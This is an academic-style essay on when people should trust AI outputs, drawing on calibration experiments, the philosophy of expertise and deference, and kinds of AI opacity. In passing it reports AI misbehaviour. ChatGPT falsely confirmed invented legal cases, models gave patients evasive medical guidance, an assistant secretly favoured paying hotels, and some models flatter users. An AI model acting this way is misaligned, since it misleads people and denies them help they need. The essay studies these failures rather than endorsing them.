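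Matched wording made participants' confidence better calibrated, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could now recognize a doubtful answer, but most did not know enough to replace it with a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. A physician who doubts an output is in a stronger position because she can examine the patient again.

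### How much stated uncertainty helps

Yona and colleagues think that language models have only a limited ability to separate their correct answers from their errors. In the studies they reviewed, the AUC, which measures this ability, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that was wrong 25 per cent of the time. The model could cut its error rate to 5 per cent by declining to answer when its confidence was low, but it then had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85 it would still have to withhold about 28 per cent, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Some of the studies tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and newer models may do better.

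Yona and colleagues want models to express uncertainty that faithfully reflects their internal state, rather than withhold doubtful answers. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is more achievable than having a model recognize all its errors, because it depends only on what happens inside the model. But the physician wants to know whether the answer is true, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge will remove them. If a model has learned something false about a rare disease, it may not warn her when she needs it to.

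Users may also misread a confidence figure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI tools at least weekly. Some took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was correct, and others the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. One interviewee suggested marking the doubtful parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that how finely a language model expresses its uncertainty affects how much people rely on it and how they check its answers.

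Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one exchange with a chatbot about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong; one recommended a starting dose of 500 mg, five times the correct dose. Participants rated accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, giving correct answers an average of 3.78 and incorrect answers an average of 3.63.

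Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was correct. Ratings averaged 3.77 for answers with high confidence and 3.62 for answers with low confidence, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, trust in the chatbot depended overwhelmingly on that. The experiment shows that people reading a single answer can find it very hard to tell whether it is correct, but because the labels were uninformative, it cannot show how much accurate labels would help.

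### Why users get poor feedback

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence figures if they find out straight away whether each output was right. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots of different colours and saw an AI system's judgement about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They then guessed whether the judgement was correct and immediately learned whether they were right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the system's confidence related to its accuracy.

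Participants who saw an overconfident system guessed correctly 55 per cent of the time in the first ten of 50 trials and 87 per cent of the time in the last ten. Those who saw an underconfident system improved from 62 to 88 per cent. In the hardest condition, high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong. Participants in this condition improved from 42 to 69 per cent on average, but 44 per cent of them largely failed to learn the pattern.

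Li and Steyvers model this learning with the equation

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c)),

where c is the system's stated confidence and v is the user's estimate of the probability that it is right. The number b represents the user's baseline trust, and w represents how strongly she responds to differences in stated confidence. After each trial, she compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts b and w in proportion to g − v. The model estimates that participants began by treating a stated confidence of 50 per cent as an accuracy of about 65 per cent.

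Haritz and colleagues argue that a user who does not understand how a system works has no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. Yet most participants in this experiment learned when to believe the system despite knowing nothing about how it worked. Feedback can apparently take the place of understanding, at least in a simple task. But the conditions were unusually good. The system was wrong half the time, so people had many errors to learn from, and an ideal observer could have used its confidence to judge correctly whether it was right 97 per cent of the time.

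Outside the laboratory, users often wait a long time to learn whether a system was right. If a physician's system predicts that a cancer will not return, she may need years to find out, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. She may also never find out. When the system clears a patient and nobody orders another test, a missed disease comes to light only if the patient gets worse and returns to the same hospital. Nor does a patient's recovery after treatment for an infection confirm the diagnosis, since the patient may never have had the infection.

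Users also learn about only some errors, because they choose what to check. In the survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 39 said they never verified a chatbot's responses, 14 said they always did, and the rest checked some of the time. Nineteen per cent said they had received no false or inaccurate responses in the past 30 days, but people who seldom check cannot easily know this. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that users tend to trust answers that include references, even fabricated ones, and that their trust typically falls when they look the references up and find them inaccurate. However, users who are reassured by the references have little reason to look them up.

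Selective checking can distort a user's trust in either direction. Suppose the physician's system makes eight errors in 100 cases, and she checks only the five outputs that look odd to her and finds that two are wrong. If she assumes the other 95 were right, she will conclude that the system is 98 per cent accurate and stop checking. If she remembers only the cases she checked, she will think it is right 60 per cent of the time. The true figure is 92 per cent, and she can't learn from either estimate that most of the errors are in rare cases.

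If she learned the outcome of every case, she would soon notice the problem. A system that is right in 68 per cent of rare cases has about a 98 per cent chance of making at least one error in ten of them. But if she learned the outcome of only one rare case in ten, she would need about 100 rare cases, or 500 patients in all, to learn ten outcomes. Her hospital could get this information much sooner by following up a random sample of patients from every department, including those whose diagnoses nobody doubted.

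## Criteria of trustworthiness, and how far to defer

A user who doesn't reliably know how often a system is right must judge it by other evidence. Laypeople have the same difficulty with human experts, especially when two of them disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can be justified in believing one expert over the other while remaining a novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) says that it is extremely unpromising for the novice to try to settle the disputed question himself, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman therefore looks for ways to assess the experts instead.

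Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, but Goldman thinks it need not be. A novice who lacks the experts' reasons for their conclusions can still have reasons to think that one expert's are better than another's. These can come from the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

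### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while a rival leaves objections unanswered, and infer that the first expert probably knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject.

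These signs are even less reliable when the source is a language model, because language models produce polished answers so easily. Marchal and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasoning may also be a plausible explanation attached to a predetermined answer.

Agreement seems more promising, but Goldman shows that numbers alone can mislead. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim H. The novice should revise his belief in H according to how much more likely this evidence is if H is true than if H is false. For X's belief alone, the ratio is

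P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

When the novice learns that Y agrees, he should multiply this by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false).

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the new ratio are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, provided that he is just as likely to adopt X's false beliefs as his true ones. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if he would sometimes have noticed X's mistake, either by investigating separately or by examining X's reasons critically.

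Suppose two language models each answer 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so an answer they agree on is correct about 99 per cent of the time. If each makes 80 per cent of the other's errors, both are right on 88 per cent and both are wrong on 8 per cent. An agreed answer is then correct about 92 per cent of the time, barely better than the 90 per cent for one model alone.

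Marchal and colleagues, who warned about overlapping data, imagine an agent that finds a fictional story about a company's collapse on social media and reports it as news, which other AI systems then repeat. A user who saw the story in five places would have only one source. The researchers do not measure how many errors current models share. The physician's own opinion may be a better check on her diagnostic system than a second model, since she can examine the patient. But she should form it before she sees the system's output, because otherwise she may just be repeating its answer.

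In *When experts disagree*, Coady says that agreement can be worth something even without independence, and he thinks Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The worth of such agreement does depend on why people follow the same source. If ten hospitals each tested several systems and chose the same one, their choice is evidence that the system is reliable. But once the physician has taken that into account, the same diagnosis from a tenth copy of the system gives her no further reason to believe it.

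Academic degrees and licences are appraisals by other experts, and Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because certifiers pass trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers accept. The nearest equivalents for AI systems are benchmark scores, regulators' approvals and auditors' reports. A medical degree is informative partly because people who pass the exams have usually also learned when a case is beyond them. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, discuss MetaMedQA, a test of whether models can detect that none of the available answers is correct. Models that scored high on standard medical tests did not necessarily have this ability.

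Developers increasingly use AI systems to appraise other AI systems. Karnatak and colleagues describe IatroBench, a 2026 test of whether models withhold medical help that people need. A language model acting as judge found no such harm in 73 per cent of the responses that a physician had rated harmful.

A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts an AI system's freedom from social and economic pressure as a possible advantage over human experts. But the system's developer has interests. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced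 AI Assistants?*, imagine someone who thinks of her AI assistant as a friend who books holidays to her taste, when its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that paid for preferential treatment. She would find this hard to discover, because developers know far more than users about what their systems optimise for. The physician likewise has reason to be as cautious about a vendor's accuracy figures as about a drug company's trial of its own drug.

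Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that a novice can check an expert's past answers without being an expert, because a question that is beyond him at one time can be easy later. When Goldman wrote, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, a driver who can't repair his car can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Someone who keeps getting such questions right is unlikely to be guessing, especially when the questions have many possible answers.

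This kind of evidence carries over best to AI systems. A hospital can test a diagnostic system on thousands of past cases with known outcomes before using it on new patients, and some philosophers call such results a reliability indicator. Most individual users are more like Goldman's juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to look up the expert witnesses' records. Records from fixed tests also become less informative when the facts a system needs change over time. Marchal and colleagues object that most tests of factual accuracy use fixed sets of questions. They want tests of whether an agent that learns of a new pope also updates related information, such as the Catholic Church's views on certain issues.

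### Recent lists of criteria

Goldman's evidence helps a novice choose between sources that already exist. Several recent papers instead set out the properties an AI system should have if people are to rely on it. Marchal and colleagues list competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Competence includes separating established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and judging whether information from other agents is sound. Falsifiability requires a system to present its claims so that others can show them to be wrong. It should give its evidence, explain how it weighed any conflicts in that evidence, and state when its conclusion would no longer hold. If the physician's system reported that its diagnosis would not hold for a patient who had recently taken steroids, she would know to ask the patient about them.

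The virtues are truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and a disposition to pursue accuracy and revise one's beliefs. Marchal and colleagues require only that a system reliably behave as a virtuous person would, whatever its internal states. They think current systems fall short, and that when these systems do pursue accuracy, it is largely to satisfy external demands, such as earning reward.

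Karnatak and colleagues ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, and they set three conditions. Epistemic humility requires a system to communicate its limits in a way the user can act on, and to keep doing so when she questions it. Epistemic access requires that she can inspect, question and contest the output. Resistance to epistemic injustice requires that the system not discount people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

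Karnatak and colleagues illustrate a lack of humility with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it replied that they were. The court later sanctioned the lawyers. Karnatak and colleagues count two failures by ChatGPT, because it gave no warning when it presented the invented cases and then confirmed that they were real. A test of only its original answer would have missed the second failure.

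On access, they cite a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues of three legal research tools that supply sources with their answers. The versions tested hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of queries. Some responses cited real cases that did not support the claim. A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for it, but she can catch a misused one only by reading it and working out what the court decided.

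The evidence on epistemic injustice includes a part of IatroBench that gave models the same clinical facts in either a patient's question or a physician's. Across five models and 22 scenarios, the models gave more complete guidance when the question came from a physician. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a medication dose, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral. Karnatak and colleagues also discuss a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan of three models that match résumés to job descriptions. In all 27 comparisons, the models favoured names associated with White men over names associated with Black men on otherwise identical résumés.

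Karnatak and colleagues hold that all three conditions are necessary, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. This standard is very demanding. The physician's system fails on access because nobody can show her why it returned its diagnosis, so her reliance on it would be unwarranted however good its record was. It is also unclear why what she may believe should depend on the system's resistance to epistemic injustice. If a system gives physicians sound advice and patients evasive advice, the patients have a serious complaint, but the physicians' grounds for believing their own advice seem no worse. Her grounds do suffer if the diagnosis changes with a patient's name, because the output then depends on something irrelevant to the disease.

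Manzini and colleagues propose two criteria, competence and alignment, where alignment means that the assistant serves the user's values and interests. They apply both to developers as well, who need the skill and the motives to build such an assistant. Alignment covers a failure the other lists could miss, since the holiday assistant might describe every hotel accurately, admit what it does not know and link to its sources, yet still steer its user towards the hotels that paid. Manzini and colleagues want users to have evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight, although they regard this as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof.

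The lists overlap more than their vocabulary suggests, and on every criterion a user can check only part of what matters.

| Criterion | Proposed by | What a user can check | What takes a specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Marchal and colleagues; Manzini and colleagues | Results in her own cases, if she learns them | Accuracy on a large and representative set of cases |
| Falsifiability or access | Marchal and colleagues; Karnatak and colleagues | Whether a cited source exists and, if she can follow it, supports the claim | Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer |
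| Virtuous behaviour or humility | Marchal and colleagues; Karnatak and colleagues | Whether the system gives warnings and keeps to them under questioning | Whether the answers with warnings are wrong more often |
| Resistance to epistemic injustice | Karnatak and colleagues | Whether an answer changes when she describes herself differently | Whether answers differ systematically across many matched cases |
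| Alignment | Manzini and colleagues | What the developer discloses about payments and sponsors | What the developer built the system to optimise |

Even specialists may need the developer's permission to find out what a system optimises for, and the methods for tracing how a large model reached an answer are still immature.

Users can also misread an honest signal. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system that answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined to answer between 40 and 70 per cent of the time, and users took this as a sign that it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the system declined less than 10 per cent of the time, and users could recognise a refusal as a judgement that the evidence was insufficient.

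### Preemption

Suppose the physician has good evidence that her system is more reliable than she is. She still has to decide what to do with her own reasons for believing one thing or another about the patient. According to Linda Zagzebski's *preemption* thesis, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that replaces one's other relevant reasons rather than simply being added to them. This reason also doesn't depend on what the authority believes, since one would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed that.

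Zagzebski holds that a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to form beliefs that survive her own reflection by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out herself. A person who lets an authority preempt her reasons still remembers them but no longer bases her belief on them. Suppose a physician who defers to a diagnostic system in this way thinks a shadow on a scan looks harmless, and the system returns a diagnosis of cancer. She believes the diagnosis as firmly as if she had formed no opinion about the shadow.

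Lange states a version of this view for AI, which he calls AI preemptionism. It applies to "artificial epistemic authorities", which are roughly systems that are much better placed than the user to answer questions in some field. The main argument for it concerns track records:

- The system is right more often than the user about questions in this field.
- If she always adopts its output, she will be right as often as it is.
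- If she also gives weight to her own reasons, they will sometimes lead her to a different answer, and she will be wrong more often as a result.
- She should therefore let its output replace her reasons.

Lange thinks standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. Authorities can overlook things a layperson knows, and users impressed by a system's record may assume it has already considered everything they could add. Preemption can also trap people in communities that have taught them to trust bad authorities. Lange thinks a bad AI system would be harder to escape than a bad human leader, because the system may control what its users read and shows no hesitation or self-doubt. Language models can express uncertainty, though often not at the right moments, so the point about self-doubt is overstated for them. Finally, Lange objects that a doctor who replaces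 her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis gives up her reasons for a belief and receives none in return.

A preemptionist can accept much of this. Under her rule, people should defer only to real authorities, and a patient may stop treating his doctor as one if the doctor tells him to take thousands of pills a day. People who think a system is infallible, or who trust a bad one, are misapplying the rule. The objection about lost reasons is harder to answer, because it applies even to an excellent system. If someone later finds a fault in the system, a doctor who based her belief on its output alone has no other support for that belief.

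### Lange's conditions for deferring

Lange's alternative is a *total evidence view*, on which the system's output is one reason among the user's others, though often a weighty one. Under his more detailed rule, she should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has shown its reliability.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
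- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the physician accepts the system's diagnosis. Since this is the ordinary case, the rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. A preemptionist could also accept the conditions about the system's field and its errors, because they concern whether the system is an authority on the question.

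The condition about disagreement is useful even when systems share most of their errors. The two models in the earlier example, which shared 80 per cent of their errors, would disagree on only 4 per cent of questions, and each would be right on half of those. When they disagree, a user should therefore lower her confidence in either answer from 90 to 50 per cent, although she learns almost nothing new when they agree.

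The views differ most over how to treat the user's own reasons. If the physician's doubts come from the scan that the system analysed, she may be counting the same evidence twice. But suppose the system is right in 92 per cent of cases like this one, and she then receives a blood test result that the system did not use and that is 20 times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong as if it is right. If the test's errors are unrelated to the system's, the odds in favour of the diagnosis fall from 92:8 to 92:160, a probability of about 37 per cent. She would be foolish to ignore the test, and a preemptionist would have to say that the system is no longer an authority for her on this question.

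If the system is opaque, she may not know what it has already considered. Lange suggests giving it the new information and asking for an updated assessment. This is sensible, but some language models tend to agree with their users, so a changed answer may reflect her evident doubt rather than the blood test. She can guard against this by entering the result in a new session without mentioning her opinion.

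### When adding one's own reasons helps

The preemptionist's best reply is that a weaker judge who adds her own reasons often lowers accuracy. Suppose the physician is right in 80 per cent of cases and the system in 92 per cent, that every diagnosis is a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 25 per cent of cases, and the system will be right in about 74 per cent of those. If she always follows the system, she will be right 92 per cent of the time. If she follows her own judgement in a random half of the disagreements, this falls to 86 per cent. A meta-analysis of experiments likewise found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Even if the physician weighed the evidence perfectly, with only these two accuracy figures to go on she could do no better than follow the system whenever they disagree,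 so the total evidence view and preemption lead to the same choice.

If she knows where the system is weak, she can do better than by always deferring to it. In the example from the discussion of calibration, the system was right in 98 per cent of common cases but only 68 per cent of rare ones, which made up a fifth of her work. If she is right in 80 per cent of both and uses her own diagnosis only in the rare cases, overall accuracy rises from 92 to 94.4 per cent. But if she also mistakes one common case in six for a rare one and overrules the system there, accuracy falls back to 92 per cent.

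Her overall accuracy therefore does not settle whether she should add her own reasons. Overruling the system helps only if she is right more often than it is in the cases where she overrules it. The track-record argument assumes that she never is, which is probably true of many laypeople but false of many experts. Lackey (2016), in *To preempt or not to preempt*, argues similarly that, as a general policy, we should neither always add human authorities' reasons to our own nor always replace ours with theirs. Philosophers still disagree about this, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people might still have towards those who know more than they do if preemption is false.

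A physician who defers by default still has to notice when one of Lange's conditions applies. *Caveat Usor* recommends combining an unquestioning attitude towards an AI system with vigilance, a readiness to suspend that attitude when signs of malfunction appear. Vigilance in this sense does not include actively looking for such signs, which the paper considers incompatible with trust. This may be enough for a satnav that directs a driver into a lake, but when a diagnostic system's wrong answers look exactly like its right ones, somebody has to look for errors, even if the physician does not.

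Lange thinks few current systems will easily qualify as authorities, although some medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation come close. He also argues that his view will protect doctors' skills, because they must stay alert for reasons to override the system. But a doctor who defers in nearly every case gets little practice at diagnosis, and the better the system is, the less practice she gets. She could record her own diagnosis before seeing the system's and compare both with what later happens to the patient. This would keep her in practice and, after enough cases, show her how often she was right when she wanted to overrule the system.

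## The ways a system's reasons are hidden, and the kinds of transparency

The physician can learn how often her system is right but not why it returned a particular diagnosis. Philosophers call such a system epistemically opaque. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008), a paper on computers in science, gives the standard definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, meaning those that bear on whether its output is right. It is essentially epistemically opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

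Under both definitions, a process is opaque to someone. A program may be opaque to a physician but not to the engineer who wrote it, and it may stop being opaque to the physician once she reads the manual. Study cannot remove essential opacity, but this kind of opacity still depends on the person's nature, since a being with far more memory and time might follow a computation that no human can. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out that writers sometimes use "opacity" for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the people trying to understand them. Humphreys's definition combines the two, so anyone who says whether a system is opaque must also say to whom.

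Humphreys thinks that most computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. By contrast, in the physics paper with 99 authors that Hardwig discusses, somebody understood each part of the experiment. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, disagrees with Humphreys about speed, and argues that the obstacles are the number of steps, which could take longer than a lifetime to check, and the difficulty of seeing how they work together to produce the result. Even a simple calculation runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can examine a record of it afterwards.

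### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, each of which calls for a different remedy: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of the models.

*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* describes a well-known case of secrecy. After Eric Loomis was convicted of eluding the police in Wisconsin in 2013, the judge consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he was denied due process because COMPAS's method was a trade secret, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. The remedy for this kind of secrecy is disclosure, and a company with a good reason to keep its method from competitors can still disclose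 it to an inspector who promises confidentiality.

Disclosure would not have helped Loomis much if he couldn't read computer code. People who lack the skill to understand a system need training, a plain account of how it works, or an expert to examine it for them.

Neither remedy works for a model that experts with full access can't follow. Burrell attributes this kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimization over a huge number of variables and the way people reason. Developers can use a simpler model, which may be less accurate, or look for better ways to analyse the complex one. Users can also judge the system by its results instead of its reasons, but whether that can justify believing its outputs is a separate question.

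A system can be opaque for all three reasons at once. If the vendor of the physician's system published every number in its model, the system would no longer be secret, but she would not understand it any better.

### Why a network's weights do not reveal its reasons

Many current AI systems, including large language models, are neural networks, which produce outputs through long sequences of simple arithmetic. In a network that checks medical scans for a disease, for example, the input is a list of numbers giving each pixel's brightness. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds up the results. In a common design, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on until the last layer produces a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system reports the disease.

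Consider a tiny network with two inputs, the brightness x₁ of a spot on the left lung and the brightness x₂ of the matching spot on the right. It has two units and a score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = h₁ + h₂

If x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.2, then h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0 and the score is 0.7. If both spots have a brightness of 0.9, the score is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the network reports a disease only in the first case. Someone who works through the arithmetic will see that the score measures how much the two spots differ in brightness. But none of the six weights, which are all 1 or −1, represents this difference. The weights also don't individually indicate whether a bright spot on the left lung counts for or against disease, since that depends on the right lung. Doubling the two weights that lead into h₁ and halving the one that leads out of it would leave every score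 unchanged, so the size of a weight means little by itself.

It is easy to make sense of six weights, but image networks can have many millions and large language models have billions. A language model also repeats its computation for each word or part of a word that it produces. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, imagine a network that recognizes dogs in pictures with 1,200 inputs. One quantity that decides its answer is

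x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅,

where each x represents the colour of a pixel. The network may be very accurate, and anyone can calculate this quantity, but it does not correspond to legs, fur or anything else that people have a word for. Researchers can sometimes recognize an edge or a colour pattern in what a unit computes, but often they cannot.

The developers can't supply the missing reasons, because they did not choose the weights. They typically start with random weights and run the network on examples with known answers. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, adjust the weights to reduce it, and repeat this many times. The developers know that each weight changed to reduce the error, but they can't infer from this what the finished network responds to in a scan. If every scan from the cancer ward had a label in the corner, for example, the network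 could have learned to use the label.

*Seeing without knowing* criticizes the assumption that seeing a system is enough to know how it works and to govern it. Publishing a network's weights is still useful in other ways, because outsiders can test their own copy on cases the vendor never tried, and a hospital can confirm that it is running the version it approved.

### What transparency can be about

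Creel considers what even expert programmers and users may not know about a system, setting aside secrecy and lack of skill. She distinguishes functional, structural and run transparency.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it. Scientists build them from separate models of the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and add patches that make the parts run together but have no theoretical justification. The scientists may know the algorithm they set out to use but not the one the patched program follows. Machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that results from it. The engineers who built the physician's system understand the training algorithm very well but know almost nothing about the resulting one.

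Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew which model they wanted to compute and ran it with two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. Neural networks often present the opposite difficulty. The code may be short and readable, and a programmer can trace each multiplication but still not see how the multiplications together allow the network to recognize a disease.

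Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a system ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the data of telescopes carried by balloons, making the result wrong even if the algorithm and the code are correct. In a hospital, a record of which scan the system received, when it received it and which version was running could reveal that a diagnosis belongs to another patient, even if nobody understands the model.

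Creel argues that a system can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Neural networks are a good counterexample to Humphreys's earlier suggestion that breaking a program into acceptable steps would also reveal its overall algorithm.

Durán and Pozzi define transparency as revealing the hidden workings of an algorithm, which is too narrow for the physician's purposes. She can also learn a great deal from facts about the training data, the tests and the organizations that use the system. If developers train a face-recognition system mostly on white people's faces, it may reject Asian applicants' passport photographs because it classifies their eyes as closed. Someone who knew what was in the training data could predict this failure without examining the system's weights. The physician should ask how many patients like hers were in the training data. She should also ask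 which hospitals the test patients came from and how the testers established the correct diagnoses.

Transparency about organizations includes disclosing who may overrule a system and how much its output affects decisions. Even if Loomis had understood COMPAS perfectly, he would not have known how much its score influenced the judge. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* classifies this lack of information as another form of opacity.

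The European Union's AI Act requires many of these kinds of transparency for high-risk systems. It sets standards for training and testing data and requires technical documentation, logs and instructions for the organizations that use a system. A developer can meet these requirements even for a network whose individual outputs nobody can explain.

### Update opacity

A user who understood last month's version of a system may not understand this month's. Hatherley named this problem update opacity in 2025, and *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) develops the idea. It occurs when an expert examining a system cannot say why it gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Suppose the physician runs an old scan through her system after an update, and the diagnosis changes from pneumonia to "normal". Over several months she had learned which warnings to take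 seriously and which diseases the system tended to miss, but she no longer knows whether any of this is still true.

An unchanged accuracy figure should not be very reassuring. Suppose the old and new versions of a diagnostic system each give a wrong yes-or-no diagnosis for 8 patients in 100, but never for the same patient. Their diagnoses then differ for 16 patients. The vendor can truthfully report that accuracy is still 92 per cent, although the new version is wrong about 8 patients whom the old one diagnosed correctly.

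Even without retraining the model, the vendor can alter the system's output by changing the threshold for reporting a disease or how the software prepares scans for the model. Hatherley notes that copies of what seems to be the same system can also behave differently at different sites because of local data or update schedules. The physician therefore can't assume that a colleague's experience at another hospital applies at hers.

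Ferrario and Hatherley describe several reasons users may not learn what they need to know about an update. Sometimes nobody recorded the relevant facts, or the record is buried in technical documentation or scattered across departments. A clinician may also have the documentation but no time to read it while treating an emergency, or may find it too technical to use, and publishing more would then make things worse.

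For this reason they reject telling users about every change. They also reject telling users nothing, which could leave them relying on outdated knowledge. Nor do they support stopping updates, because a system that never changes will gradually fit the world less well. They propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose, and to whom. For example, a hospital might warn its physicians whenever the detection rate for any disease fell by more than two percentage points. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but many smaller changes that it permits can still affect how users should interpret a system's output.

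The physician would learn from such a warning to be more careful about that disease, but not why the diagnosis for her old scan had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley think users can do without a complete causal explanation if they understand the main basis of the difference well enough to act on it. But for some updates to a neural network, even the developers may know only that the outputs differ. Hatherley also suggests that developers could constrain updates so that a system keeps behaving the same way where continuity matters. This would protect what users have learned about the system, but it would sometimes also preserve an old error.

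### Whether people apply a double standard to machines

Suppose the physician sees a patient with a mild fever and is immediately sure that he has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a nurse asks how she knows, she can only say that he looks wrong. On Humphreys's definition, her recognition of the disease is epistemically opaque to her. Hospitals employ physicians like her and value their experience, so it may seem unfair to reject a machine because its reasons are hidden.

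Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. People can give reasons for their decisions, but these reasons do not reveal the mental processes that produced them. Zerilli and colleagues quote another researcher who says that much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds and on whether the decision-maker likes the applicant, so a well-groomed person is more likely to get a loan than an unshaven one. People are also often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Bonezzi and colleagues, who think that people demand explanations from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

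Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations of automated decisions, but they object to the demand that these explanations expose a system's inner workings. They draw on Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, her friends understand her decision, and an account of her neurons would not help them. Zerilli and colleagues think automated decisions should be explained in the same general way, for example by stating which factors counted most and what would have changed the result.

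In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords said that no AI system should be used where it could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues argue against proposals like this one. They say that such a rule could keep deep neural networks out of the fields where the networks would do the most good, and that the people who now make decisions in those fields could not meet the same standard.

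Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken. There is good reason to doubt the second premise, since a judge and a risk-scoring program could be equally opaque and both be less transparent to a defendant than they should be. The first premise is also too simple, because a human may be more transparent than a machine in one respect and less so in another.

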